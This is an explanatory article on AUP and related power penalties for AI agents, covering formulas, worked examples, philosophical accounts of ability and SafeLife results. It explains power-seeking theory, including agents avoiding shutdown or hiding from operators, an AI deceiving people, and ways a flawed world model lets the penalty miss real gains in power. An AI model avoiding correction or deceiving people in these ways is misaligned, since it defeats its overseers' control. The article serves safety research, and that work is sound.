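# Power penalties computed from an AI agent's own world model and value estimates

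## How a power penalty is computed

A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when an action changes how much the agent could achieve. The agent still earns reward for its task, but it earns less if its way of completing the task also gives it new abilities or destroys old ones. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner proposed in 2018 and later developed with co-authors. Because no sensor can measure power directly, a program in AUP and most related designs calculates it from other numbers, most of which the agent has usually learned by trial and error.

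### Rewards, values and world models

These designs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving feedback. At each time step the agent is in some state s (for example, the position of every object on a game board). It takes an action a and receives a numerical reward R(s,a). The world then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

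The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, puts present and future rewards on a common scale by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. A reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 today if γ = 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ = 0.99. A low γ makes an agent short-sighted, and any measure of that agent's power will also give little weight to distant options.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. This total depends on the policy, and the optimal value is the total under the best policy there is. A value function assigns such a number to every state. A Q-value does the same for a state and a first action together: Q(s,a) is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-values obey a simple relation:

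Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (expected size of the best Q-value in the next state)

The agent can also use the relation to learn Q. In Q-learning, it starts with arbitrary values, acts, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its stored Q(s,a) a little toward the relation's right-hand side. In a small world, the stored values converge to the true ones after enough visits to every state.

A world model is a learned model that an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. The agent can plan by simulating several courses of action and comparing the results. A Q-learner doesn't need an explicit world model, because each Q-value already combines a fallible forecast of consequences and a sum of rewards into one number.

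### Why anyone would penalize power

Reward functions are easy to get wrong. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the example of a robotic factory assistant. If a faulty reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and lose little, but if it leads the robot to break expensive equipment, they will correct it too late to prevent the damage. They proposed protecting the agent's ability to pursue the right goal, even when that goal is unknown. Breaking machinery or spilling paint makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

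That argument concerns lost abilities. Gains in ability raise a separate worry, that people may no longer be able to correct the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep a range of options open. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have these symmetries, and an agent that has shut down has no options left. So an agent with a slightly wrong reward will often get the most reward by avoiding the people who would correct it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for limiting what such an agent can do. Unless the reward specification is astronomically detailed, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than an agent that ignores it, while a sufficiently limited agent can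 do better.

None of this shows that a penalty in the reward is the right tool. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), collects the AUP work. Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that the dissertation contains no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### The AUP penalty

AUP relies on auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that serve only to measure power. For each one, the method compares how well the agent could do after a given action with how well it could do after doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average these differences and subtract the result from the task reward:

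R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · average over i of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

Here R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and i indexes the auxiliary goals. Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility for goal i after the agent takes action a, meaning the highest expected total reward it could then get by pursuing only goal i. The symbol ∅ is the no-op, or doing nothing, so Q_i(s,∅) is the baseline. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the penalty per unit of change; at λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero because the two Q-values are then equal.

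The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in attainable utility as well as losses. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes only losses, namely states that the agent can no longer reach as easily. *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, explains why gains count too. Suppose that the operators are about to shut the agent down. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal is low. If it hides in the factory, its attainable utility for all of those goals rises. Hiding would therefore incur a large penalty when absolute change is penalized, but none when only losses are.

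Their 2019 version also divides the penalty by a scale, normally the sum of the baseline values Q_i(s,∅), because units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten makes its Q-values ten times larger but doesn't change the best behavior for that goal. Scaling also makes λ easier to interpret. In their gridworlds (small game boards on which the agent moves from square to square), reaching the goal square usually ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ. Since the reward was 1, the agent was left with 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

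The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. The 2019 experiments used randomly drawn goals, thirty by default, and as few as five were enough to change the agent's behavior in the intended way. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so a few arbitrary goals can substitute for the one the designers failed to specify.

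### A worked example: paint and a closet

A toy problem from 2018 shows the arithmetic. An agent stands near a bucket of red paint and next to a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket and permanently paint a neighboring square, or enter the closet. Its task reward is 1 if the square ends up painted. Four auxiliary goals are each worth 1 if their condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the best score still attainable on each goal after each action.

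| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After knocking over the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average change from doing nothing** | 0 | **1/4** | **1/2** |

Knocking over the paint rules out one of the four goals, so its penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out two, because an agent inside the closet can neither paint the square nor be outside, so its penalty is 1/2. The example's settings amount to λ = 2. Knocking over the paint therefore scores 1 − 2 · 1/4 = 1/2, entering the closet scores 0 − 2 · 1/2 = −1, and doing nothing scores 0. The agent knocks over the paint and then stops.

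The agent can still take an irreversible action when the task reward outweighs the penalty, as it does here. The penalty does not depend on whether the action makes a mess. Permanently cleaning a dirty square, with "clean" and "dirty" as the first two goals, would receive the same penalty of 1/4.

### Two other measures of power

Empowerment comes from information theory and makes no reference to goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

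empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the later sensor reading S′ carries about the action A, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. The measure therefore depends on what the agent could cause and detect, regardless of what it then does. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states the agent can reach. For an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put, the value over a single step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, in a corner, where walls block two of the moves, and to zero in a sealed cell.

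Average optimal value keeps the goals and averages over them: draw a reward function R at random from some distribution, find the optimal value of state s for that reward, and take the mean over many draws. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues adjust this average and call the result POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s,γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s,γ) − R(s)]

V_R(s,γ) is the optimal value of s for reward R, and E is the mean over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the mean of the larger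 of two draws. These results depend heavily on the distribution. For example, shutdown has the highest POWER if the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down.

AUP is closely related to POWER, but it uses a finite list of goals instead of a distribution and compares two actions instead of scoring one state. The two can disagree because AUP drops the sign of each goal's change in value before averaging. An action that makes half of the goals easier and the other half harder by the same amount therefore incurs a penalty, even though it leaves the average value unchanged.

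Empowerment is less closely related. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed it as a penalty term, to keep agents out of positions from which they could easily cause side effects. Turner and colleagues object in *Conservative Agency* that the measure depends too much on how the designers encode the agent's actions. It also requires computing a channel capacity, which *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes as notoriously hard to compute, so practitioners approximate it, sometimes with neural networks. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compared empowerment with a measure of goal attainment in randomly generated environments. They studied the power of humans whom an AI assists, but the same mathematics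 applies to an AI agent's own power. The two scores were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. The paper shows separately that an agent can have a great deal of influence over things that matter to no goal, a further source of disagreement that the simulations excluded by design.

### The chain of computation

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the measurement of impact into a baseline, a measure of difference and a prediction model. They add that if the agent itself estimates the features of the world and the effects of its actions, the result is the agent's belief about its impact. Working AUP code has six links between the world and the policy. The table shows who supplies each one in the 2019 gridworlds and in the 2020 experiments on SafeLife, a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life.

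| Link | What it supplies | Does the agent learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A description of the state | Gridworlds: no, the designers provide it. SafeLife: partly, since an encoder network learns to compress what the agent sees |
| Auxiliary goals | Reward functions over that description | Gridworlds: no, they are random draws. SafeLife: yes, the encoder's output is the goal |
| Value estimates | Q_i(s,a) for each goal and action | Yes |
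| Predicted baseline | Q_i(s,∅), or a forecast of longer inaction | Yes, if it comes from the learned Q-values; a longer forecast also needs a world model |
| Penalty | The average absolute difference, times λ | No, this is fixed arithmetic |
| Policy update | A policy that earns task reward minus penalty | Yes |

In the gridworld version, the designers draw thirty random reward functions to serve as auxiliary goals. The agent acts at random for 4,000 episodes of at most twenty steps each, then spends another 2,000 mostly taking the action that currently looks best under the penalized reward. After every step it updates thirty-one tables of Q-values. Thirty of them track the auxiliary goals, and the agent updates each using only that goal's reward. The last table governs behavior, and its reward is the task reward minus the penalty. The agent computes the penalty from the current values in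 the other thirty tables, so the reward used to train the policy changes as those tables change.

In this version, the program finds the baseline by looking up the no-op in the same table, then subtracts. This misses effects that take several steps to appear. To capture those, Turner and colleagues used planning agents that simulate longer periods of inaction. They gave these agents perfect models of the gridworlds, but an agent outside a gridworld would have to learn its model.

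SafeLife has billions of states, too many for tables, so neural networks are used instead. The penalty arithmetic is then the only one of the six links that isn't learned, and it cannot detect errors in the earlier links. If the features omit something, no auxiliary goal can refer to it. An error in a value estimate cancels if it is the same for the action and the no-op, but directly changes the reward if it affects only one of them.

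### Exact in theory, learned in practice

The definitions above concern exact optimal values. The theorems about POWER describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend them to policies that real systems learn. The AUP formula also uses the optimal Q-function, but in the 2020 paper Turner and colleagues note that in practice the learned Q_i is "a stand-in" for the optimal one. *Conservative Agency* proves that Q-learning converges in the long run, for both the penalty and the policy, but the proof does not limit the error after 6,000 episodes.

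The substitution can change the penalty in the paint example. The table there is exact because the agent had a correct model of a very small world and could search through it. If the agent's model instead treated the paint as washable, the 0 in the second row would become a 1, the penalty for knocking over the bucket would fall from 1/4 to 0, and the action's score would rise from 1/2 to 1, even though the paint would be just as permanent. Salge and colleagues likewise note that an agent computes its own approximation of empowerment, which a poor world model skews.

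### Use in 2025 and 2026

No deployed AI system appears to use a power penalty of this kind. Recent work consists of prototypes and theory, and most of it leaves out either the power estimate or the penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest successor to AUP, a method for supervising language-model agents. It keeps the form of the AUP formula but replaces the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple checks. The paper's reasons for the change partly explain why AUP itself has not spread. AUP requires an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to choose λ. Producing thirty tables of Q-values is manageable on a game board, but there is no obvious way to produce even one for an agent that edits software or handles correspondence.

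*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) stays closer to the original idea. It describes an assistant that cannot observe the whole state of the world and so holds a probability distribution over possible states. The penalty is the average change in the expected values of several auxiliary utilities under that distribution from before an action to after it. Avoiding the penalty has lower priority than deference to humans, access to the off switch and truthfulness, but higher priority than the task. The paper proves theorems about this design but does not test it in a trained system.

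Other projects limit or measure power without penalizing it. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, define a language-model agent's power as the set of software tools available to it. A separate model predicts where each tool call would lead, and the system withholds tools that could cause an unsafe state, rather than subtracting a penalty from any reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents, as a complement to tests of task success. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the older research on side effects to a more mundane remedy, stating a tool's effects in the interface that the agent reads.

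Penalties are still used where a program can check for violations. *RLVP* (2026) describes agent training that subtracts reward for verifiable violations during a task and rewards the final outcome. With only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run because the policy became harmless but inactive. AUP has the same weakness because its no-op action never incurs a penalty.

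## The power an agent has and the power it believes it has

In AUP, attainable utility is the highest expected total reward that an agent could get for a goal. "Could get" is ambiguous when the agent lacks information. It may mean what the agent would get by following the best strategy (whether or not it knows which strategy that is), what it predicts it would get, or what it would actually get if it tried. These amounts are the same for an agent that knows its world perfectly, but they can differ widely for an ignorant or mistaken one, and the penalty then depends on which of them the designers meant.

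### One safe, three numbers

For example, the only auxiliary goal might be to open a safe, with a reward of 1 at the moment it opens. Only one of 1,000 possible codes works, and the lock allows only one try.

Full-information power is what the best possible strategy would achieve. Here it is 1 whatever the agent believes, because some code opens the safe. Expected power is what the agent expects to achieve, which here is the probability it gives to the code it thinks most likely. Realized power is what the agent would actually achieve if it pursued the goal and acted on its beliefs.

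Let c be the true state of affairs (here, the code that works) and b the agent's probability distribution over the possibilities. V(π,c) is the total reward that policy π earns if c is true.

full-information power = maximum over π of V(π,c)

expected power = maximum over π of the average of V(π,c′), with c′ drawn from b

realized power = V(π_b,c), where π_b is the policy with the highest average in the line above

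| What the agent believes | Full-information power | Expected power | Realized power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain of the right code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It considers all codes equally likely | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 on average |
| It is certain of a wrong code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It gives the right code 1% and spreads the rest evenly | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The agent in the last row is underconfident. It gives the right code a probability of only one percent, but that is about ten times the probability it gives any other code, so it dials the right one.

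Realized power can never exceed full-information power, because no policy beats the best one. Expected power can exceed it. For example, an agent convinced that a welded-shut safe has a working code has an expected power of 1, although no policy would open it. If the agent's beliefs turn out to be true as often as its probabilities imply, expected and realized power agree on average over many safes, but they can still differ for any one safe.

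The learned Q-values in AUP come closest to expected power, since they are forecasts that the agent has built from its own experience.

### What it costs to read a note

Now suppose that a note with the code lies on a desk next to the safe. The agent does not know the code but knows that the note contains it. Reading the note takes one time step, and the agent can dial at any later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, opening the safe one step from now is worth γ = 0.99, and opening it two steps from now is worth γ² ≈ 0.98.

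| Measure and situation | Value if the agent reads now | Value if it does nothing now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected power, the note stays on the desk | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 0.01 |
| Expected power, somebody is about to shred the note | 0.99 | 0.001 | about 0.99 |
| Full-information power, either situation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

If the note stays where it is, an agent that does nothing now can read it at the next step and dial the code one step after that. Doing nothing only delays the agent by one step, a difference of γ − γ² = 0.0099. If somebody is about to shred the note, an agent that does nothing will have to guess the code, and its chance of success falls to one in a thousand. Full-information power is the same in all these cases, because the best strategy is to dial the right code at the next step, which doesn't require the note.

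The agent learns the same code in both situations and can do the same things with it afterwards, but the penalty for reading the note about to be shredded is a hundred times the penalty for reading the permanent note. The 2019 version of AUP makes the gap much wider because it divides the penalty by the baseline value. With this goal alone and λ = 1, the scaled penalty is about 0.01 for the permanent note and 999 for the one about to be shredded. Additional auxiliary goals would lower the second number, since their baseline values are added to the same sum.

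A penalty based on expected power is therefore partly a penalty on learning, and how bad that is depends on what the agent learns. Learning a code that helps with only one of thirty auxiliary goals adds a thirtieth of these differences to the average. Learning an administrator's password that helps with nearly all of them adds almost the full amount, and a designer may well want the agent to hesitate before learning it. But the penalty also applies to a warehouse robot that has to read work orders before they scroll off a screen. Learning is most of that robot's job, and with a high enough λ it would do better by not reading the orders.

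A penalty on full-information power has the opposite defect. It never penalizes the agent for learning something, even a password, because full-information power includes from the start every strategy that the information could reveal.

Expected power can also miss learning that matters a great deal. Suppose that the agent is 99.9% sure of a wrong code. It expects to open the safe with or without the note, so by its own estimate reading the note raises its prospects from about 0.989 to 0.99. The resulting difference is 0.001, even if somebody is about to shred the note. The agent's realized power, meanwhile, rises from 0 to 0.99. (An agent whose world model contains no safe at all is worse off still, since it has no belief about the code to correct.)

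### Turner's firing squad

Alexander Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, raised a related problem in a short talk in June 2020. The talk applied average optimal value, the quantity behind POWER, to a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Turner argued that the person would probably still score as powerful, which is absurd. Human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The optimal policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

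The example depends on a guess about brains. In the comments, one reader was unsure that such twitches exist, while another thought epilepsy made the idea credible. The locked safe example supports the same conclusion without that guess, because a winning code exists by construction.

Turner's favored solution was to replace the best policy with the policy that a particular learning algorithm would find. The algorithm, A, takes a history of observations h and a goal R and produces a policy A(h,R). If V_R(h;π) stands for the total reward that policy π would earn for goal R from that point on, the proposal becomes:

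power of A after h = average over R of V_R(h; A(h,R))

This formula measures realized power, averaged over many goals. It uses A(h,R) where POWER uses the best policy for R. A learning algorithm of human ability would not find the twitches, so the formula rates the prisoner as nearly powerless.

The audience asked how one would apply this. Daniel Filan pointed out that a trained system, such as an agent that plays Atari games, is the product of a learning algorithm and has no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner agreed that this would be a worry for an implementation and described the proposal as a conceptual tool for now. AUP avoids Filan's problem by learning separate Q-values for every auxiliary goal, but those values describe imaginary agents that pursue the auxiliary goals, and the trained agent might be better or worse at pursuing those goals.

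A commenter on the talk wrote that existing methods penalize an action by how well "a maximizer that takes my place" could then do on many goals. The alternative is to penalize it by how well the agent expects that it would do on those goals itself. An agent that has decided to take a first step toward a button that grants omnipotence may expect to take the remaining steps too, so even the first would incur a large penalty. But if that step also leads toward the agent's ordinary task, the agent can expect the penalty to stop it before it reaches the button, and the step then seems harmless. This is a good reason to leave the penalty out of any forecast of what the agent could do.

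Rob Miles asked how power could change under such a definition. If an agent in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power already. Turner called this the big issue with optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs about the future has already counted the power it expects to gain, so it notices a gain only when something surprises it, for example when somebody lets it out.

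An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and it can't exceed the value of the current state, which is the Q-value of the best available action. If rewards are never negative, the expected value of the next state is at most 1/γ times the current value. At γ = 0.99, this constraint means that an agent can't expect its attainable utility for any goal to grow by more than about 1% in one step. Reading the permanent note reaches this maximum exactly, because it raises the value from 0.99 to 1.

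An action that raises attainable utility receives a large penalty only if the agent would lose the opportunity by doing nothing. An agent that could leave its box at any time receives almost no penalty for leaving. If the agent instead gets out by a lucky accident, the gain may be large, but the agent's earlier forecast could not have included it.

### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one

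The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Philosophers and computer scientists have used locked safes to think about ability for decades, because they show a difficulty with relating agents to actions. "Opening the safe" and "dialing 417" may be the same action, but an agent may know how to do it under only one of those descriptions.

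In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz imagines that Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. On a classical analysis, "Maisy can open the safe" is true if the relevant facts about her and her surroundings are compatible with her opening it. That makes the sentence true, since she might dial the right combination by luck, but intuitively it is false. Schwarz argues that statements about ability have one reading on which accidental success is enough, and a more demanding one that is central to questions about what somebody ought to do. According to the blog post *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, the philosopher David Lewis used the same example. The post adds that nothing prevents a bad darts player from hitting the bull's-eye either, yet people hesitate to call that an ability.

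In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) objected that AI planning programs of the time were typically built on the assumption that an agent can achieve a result if it is physically able to perform some action that produces it. Anyone with normal hands can make the movements that open a safe, but only someone who knows the combination knows which ones to make. Moore wanted one general principle to cover safes, telephone numbers and blocks that a robot has to push to a certain place: to use an action for a purpose, an agent must know what action to take. Moore also observed that a person who has the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper first. The idle agent's 0.98 in the note example reflects the same idea, because expected power includes what the agent could still find out.

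Later logics express the difference through the order of "the agent knows" and "there is". The agent may know that there is a code that opens the safe, or there may be a code that the agent knows opens the safe. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) calls the first, weaker condition de dicto knowledge of a strategy and the second de re knowledge. Only de re knowledge guarantees that an agent can act on a strategy. The paper illustrates the two conditions with a game in which player A picks a value, player B then picks one without knowing A's choice, and B wins if the values differ. B knows that a winning move exists but not which move it is.

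Other papers draw much the same distinction. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020), a team's strategy is objectively winning if it wins from the actual starting position. It is subjectively winning if everyone on the team also knows that it wins, meaning that it works from every starting position that any of them considers possible. At the safe there are 1,000 such positions, and each code works in only one of them. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), which studies how intelligence reports change what a coalition can do, says that a coalition has strategic power only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one and knows what it is. In one of the paper's examples, the British learn from a report that they could save a convoy but not how, so they still lack the power to save it. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, in *Ability and knowledge*, would say that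 the British have the ability in a causal sense but not in an epistemic one.

Having a strategy corresponds closely to full-information power. Know-how is related to expected power but differs from it in two ways that matter for a penalty. First, know-how is all or nothing. If the agent rules out 998 of the 1,000 codes, its expected power rises from 0.001 to 0.5, but it still lacks know-how. Second, an agent can only know what is true, so an agent that is certain of a wrong code has no know-how, even though its expected power is 1. Logics of knowledge therefore handle ignorance better than error, which is the more serious problem for an agent that computes its own penalty.

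### Strategies that an agent could find

Turner's proposal also needs an account of which strategies an agent could find. In the discussion after the talk, Ben Pace said that the proposal relied heavily on "attainability" and that he could not define which solutions a human, or a given AI, could discover. Turner suggested limiting how many observations the algorithm receives, or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted to having no clean answer.

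One line of research limits the complexity of strategies. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) represents a strategy as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and measures its complexity by the number of symbols in the conditions. Only strategies below a chosen bound count toward a person's abilities. The measure is meant to reflect the effort of devising, memorizing and executing the strategy. In the safe example, it fails to capture the effort of devising, because "Whatever happens, dial 417" is about as simple as a strategy can be, but an agent that doesn't know the code would still have to find it.

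Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, raise a different problem with fixed bounds, which is that they are arbitrary. There is no clear reason why a ten-symbol strategy for getting an espresso should be simple enough and an eleven-symbol one too complex. They instead consider how the effort grows as the situation becomes more complicated. Their strategies are computer programs that take a description of the situation and the events so far, and return the next action. An agent has an ability if a single program succeeds in a whole family of situations, from small to arbitrarily large, and its running time grows no faster than a chosen limit.

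In one example, two users of a coffee machine, Alice and Bob, press buttons to request sugar or skip it. Alice makes the first half of the choices, and Bob then makes the rest. The machine counts the requests, computes the Fibonacci number for that count, and uses its binary digits to decide whose coffee gets sugar. Because Bob moves last, he can calculate which choice will get sugar in his own coffee. But the time this takes him grows exponentially with the number of cups if he calculates in the most straightforward way. Dima and Jamroga prove more generally that an agent can achieve some things with exponential time that it can't achieve with polynomial time.

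This comes closer to answering Pace. The prisoner's twitches may be easy to perform, but a program might need an enormous amount of time to work them out from a description of the soldiers' brains. It couldn't just contain the answer for one squad, because it has to succeed against all of them. (The paper also defines an "adaptive" ability, which allows a different program for each case, and shows that the two notions differ.) Limits on computation help less with the safe example, because an agent with no clue to the code lacks information that more time to think wouldn't supply.

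The definition has a serious drawback as the basis for a penalty. The paper proves that whether an agent has such an ability is undecidable, even for severely restricted inputs, so no program can answer correctly in every case. Fixed limits make the problem more tractable. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) adds noisy perception and actions that use up resources to the rule-based approach. It shows that a program can check ability in polynomial time once the designers fix both the complexity of strategies and the resources available for actions, but it leaves knowledge and belief to future work. Turner's time limit is cruder than either approach but easy to apply, since designers just run the algorithm on each goal for an hour and record how well it does. The result is only a lower bound, because a longer search might find something better.

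### Which notion a penalty needs

The political philosopher Peter Morriss advised people to specify what they are trying to analyze before they analyze it, and Jaster takes up this advice in *Agents' Abilities*. For a power penalty, that means starting from its purpose, which is to limit what an agent could do in pursuit of a goal that may be wrong.

Know-how is the right notion for deciding whether to blame Maisy for leaving the safe shut, but it is too demanding a standard for assessing safety, because a lucky guess also opens the safe. If the lock allowed 500 tries, an agent with no information would lack know-how but still have an even chance of getting in.

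Realized power, averaged over many goals as in Turner's proposal, is the best target, because the danger an agent poses depends on what it would bring about with the beliefs and search methods it actually has. Realized power is low for the prisoner, and it rises when the mistaken agent reads the note. But an agent can't calculate its own realized power. It would have to know which of its beliefs are false, and then it would no longer hold them. Someone who knows the code could measure the agent's realized power by watching what it dials.

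An agent can calculate its expected power, so this is the natural substitute for its real power. The substitute works reasonably well when the agent's beliefs are well calibrated. It fails worst when the agent is overconfident and happens to do something that corrects the mistake, because its real power then increases sharply while its measured power barely changes.

Expectations are also easier to manipulate than facts. The comments under Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* discuss this for a related case, an AI that tries to preserve what people can attain. If the AI preserves what people expect to attain, it can do so effectively by deceiving them. It might also distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing would lower the driver's expectations. Preserving what people can really attain avoids the deception, but it is unclear how to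 do this when people care about things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. Turner replied that the formal definitions were not yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective, and that AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalizing the agent for actions that would disempower people catastrophically.

Full-information power works poorly in a penalty because the prisoner and the agent without the code already score close to the maximum, so almost nothing they learn could raise their scores. It is more useful as an upper bound on an agent's power. Dima and Jamroga mention a standard security requirement of this sort, that an intruder must be unable to log in as another user, however clever their strategy. If a system meets that requirement, its operators don't need to know what the agent believes or how well it searches.

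The permanent note is a case where such a ceiling is more useful than a penalty. The agent calculates a penalty of 0.01 for reading the note, because the code was always within reach. A larger λ would raise that penalty, but it would raise the penalty for reading everything else in the same proportion. The operators would do better to remove the note and change the code before the agent arrives, and to replace the lock if the agent could try all 1,000 codes.

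## Auxiliary goals built from learned features

In the safe examples, a person chose the single auxiliary goal because it mattered. AUP normally draws its goals at random. In the 2019 gridworlds, it did this by assigning a separate random reward to every state, but that method doesn't work in a world as large as SafeLife. Turner and colleagues therefore built their 2020 goals from features that a neural network had learned, which raises the question of what happens when the features omit something.

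### Why random rewards over states stop working

When rewards are assigned to raw states at random, one state's reward gives no information about another's, even if the two states differ by a single square. In a small world, the agent can still learn the values because it can visit every state many times and store a separate value for each. In a large world, it rarely sees the same state twice, so it has to generalize from states it has seen to similar ones, and random rewards have no pattern to generalize from. Turner and colleagues concluded that learning Q-functions for such rewards in SafeLife would take an extreme amount of experience.

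Their alternative was to use an encoder network, which summarizes what the agent sees in a few numbers called latent variables. The reward is one of these numbers or a weighted sum of them, and the auxiliary goal is to make it as high as possible. Since similar images usually get similar numbers, a second network can learn to predict how much of this reward each action leads to.

### The SafeLife pipeline

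A SafeLife agent walks around a large grid of live and dead cells. It sees a window of 25 × 25 squares and can create or destroy cells next to it. In "append" tasks it gets reward for maintaining gray cells in marked areas, and in "prune" tasks for removing red cells. It gets no reward for green cells. The side effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never interfered, and each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4 points.

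Training had four stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, spread over eight levels. The program shrank each recorded frame and reduced its colors to brightness values.
2. These frames trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder that tries to rebuild the frame from the encoder's output. The output here was a single number. Once training ended, that number became the auxiliary reward.
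3. For one million steps, an agent pursued only the auxiliary reward, and a network learned the Q-values for it.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The auxiliary Q-network stayed fixed throughout, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. With too high a λ, the agent would have chosen inaction before it could adapt.

Nobody told the encoder about green cells, and it never saw the color green.

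### How good were the features?

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but without the penalty. They also tried an auxiliary goal that takes less compute and needs no encoder. This "random projection" multiplies each pixel of the shrunken frame by a fixed random weight and sums the results.

| Task | Side effects with the encoder goal, as a share of plain PPO's | Side effects with the random projection |
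|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Slightly below plain PPO's |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Slightly worse than with the encoder |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 39% | 52% of plain PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same as plain PPO's |

The encoder goal did better on every task, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the encoder may provide more structure than a random projection. But a weaker penalty could explain part of the gap, because their list of settings gives λ as 0.001 for the projection, a hundredth of the encoder's final value. They also describe the projection's performance on append-spawn inconsistently, calling it extremely poor and then reporting the 48% cut behind the figure in the table.

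Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy. Side effects mostly increased as the number of latent variables rose from 1 to 64, even though one would expect an encoder with more variables to preserve more of the picture and give a better penalty. Goals built from more variables were harder to learn, so the Q-values were presumably worse. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of levels in training. With a single latent variable, task reward fell as well, and they speculate that one number can't properly encode so many levels. When every episode took place in a new level, an encoder with 16 variables looked promising. For each number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than plain PPO.

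Performance was good with one auxiliary goal and poor with four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Part of the reason may be that these runs used only one latent variable, so every goal was that variable or a positive multiple of it. The extra goals added Q-networks to train without adding variety.

These results are weak evidence that the features captured power. The score counts disturbed green cells, and nobody checked whether the auxiliary Q-values tracked what the agent could do. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty might partly work as a shaping reward, extra feedback that speeds up learning. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The default setting left 27.8% of PPO's side effects in the main comparison but just over half in later runs on the same task, and results depended noticeably on which levels the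 program generated.

### Features that support many goals

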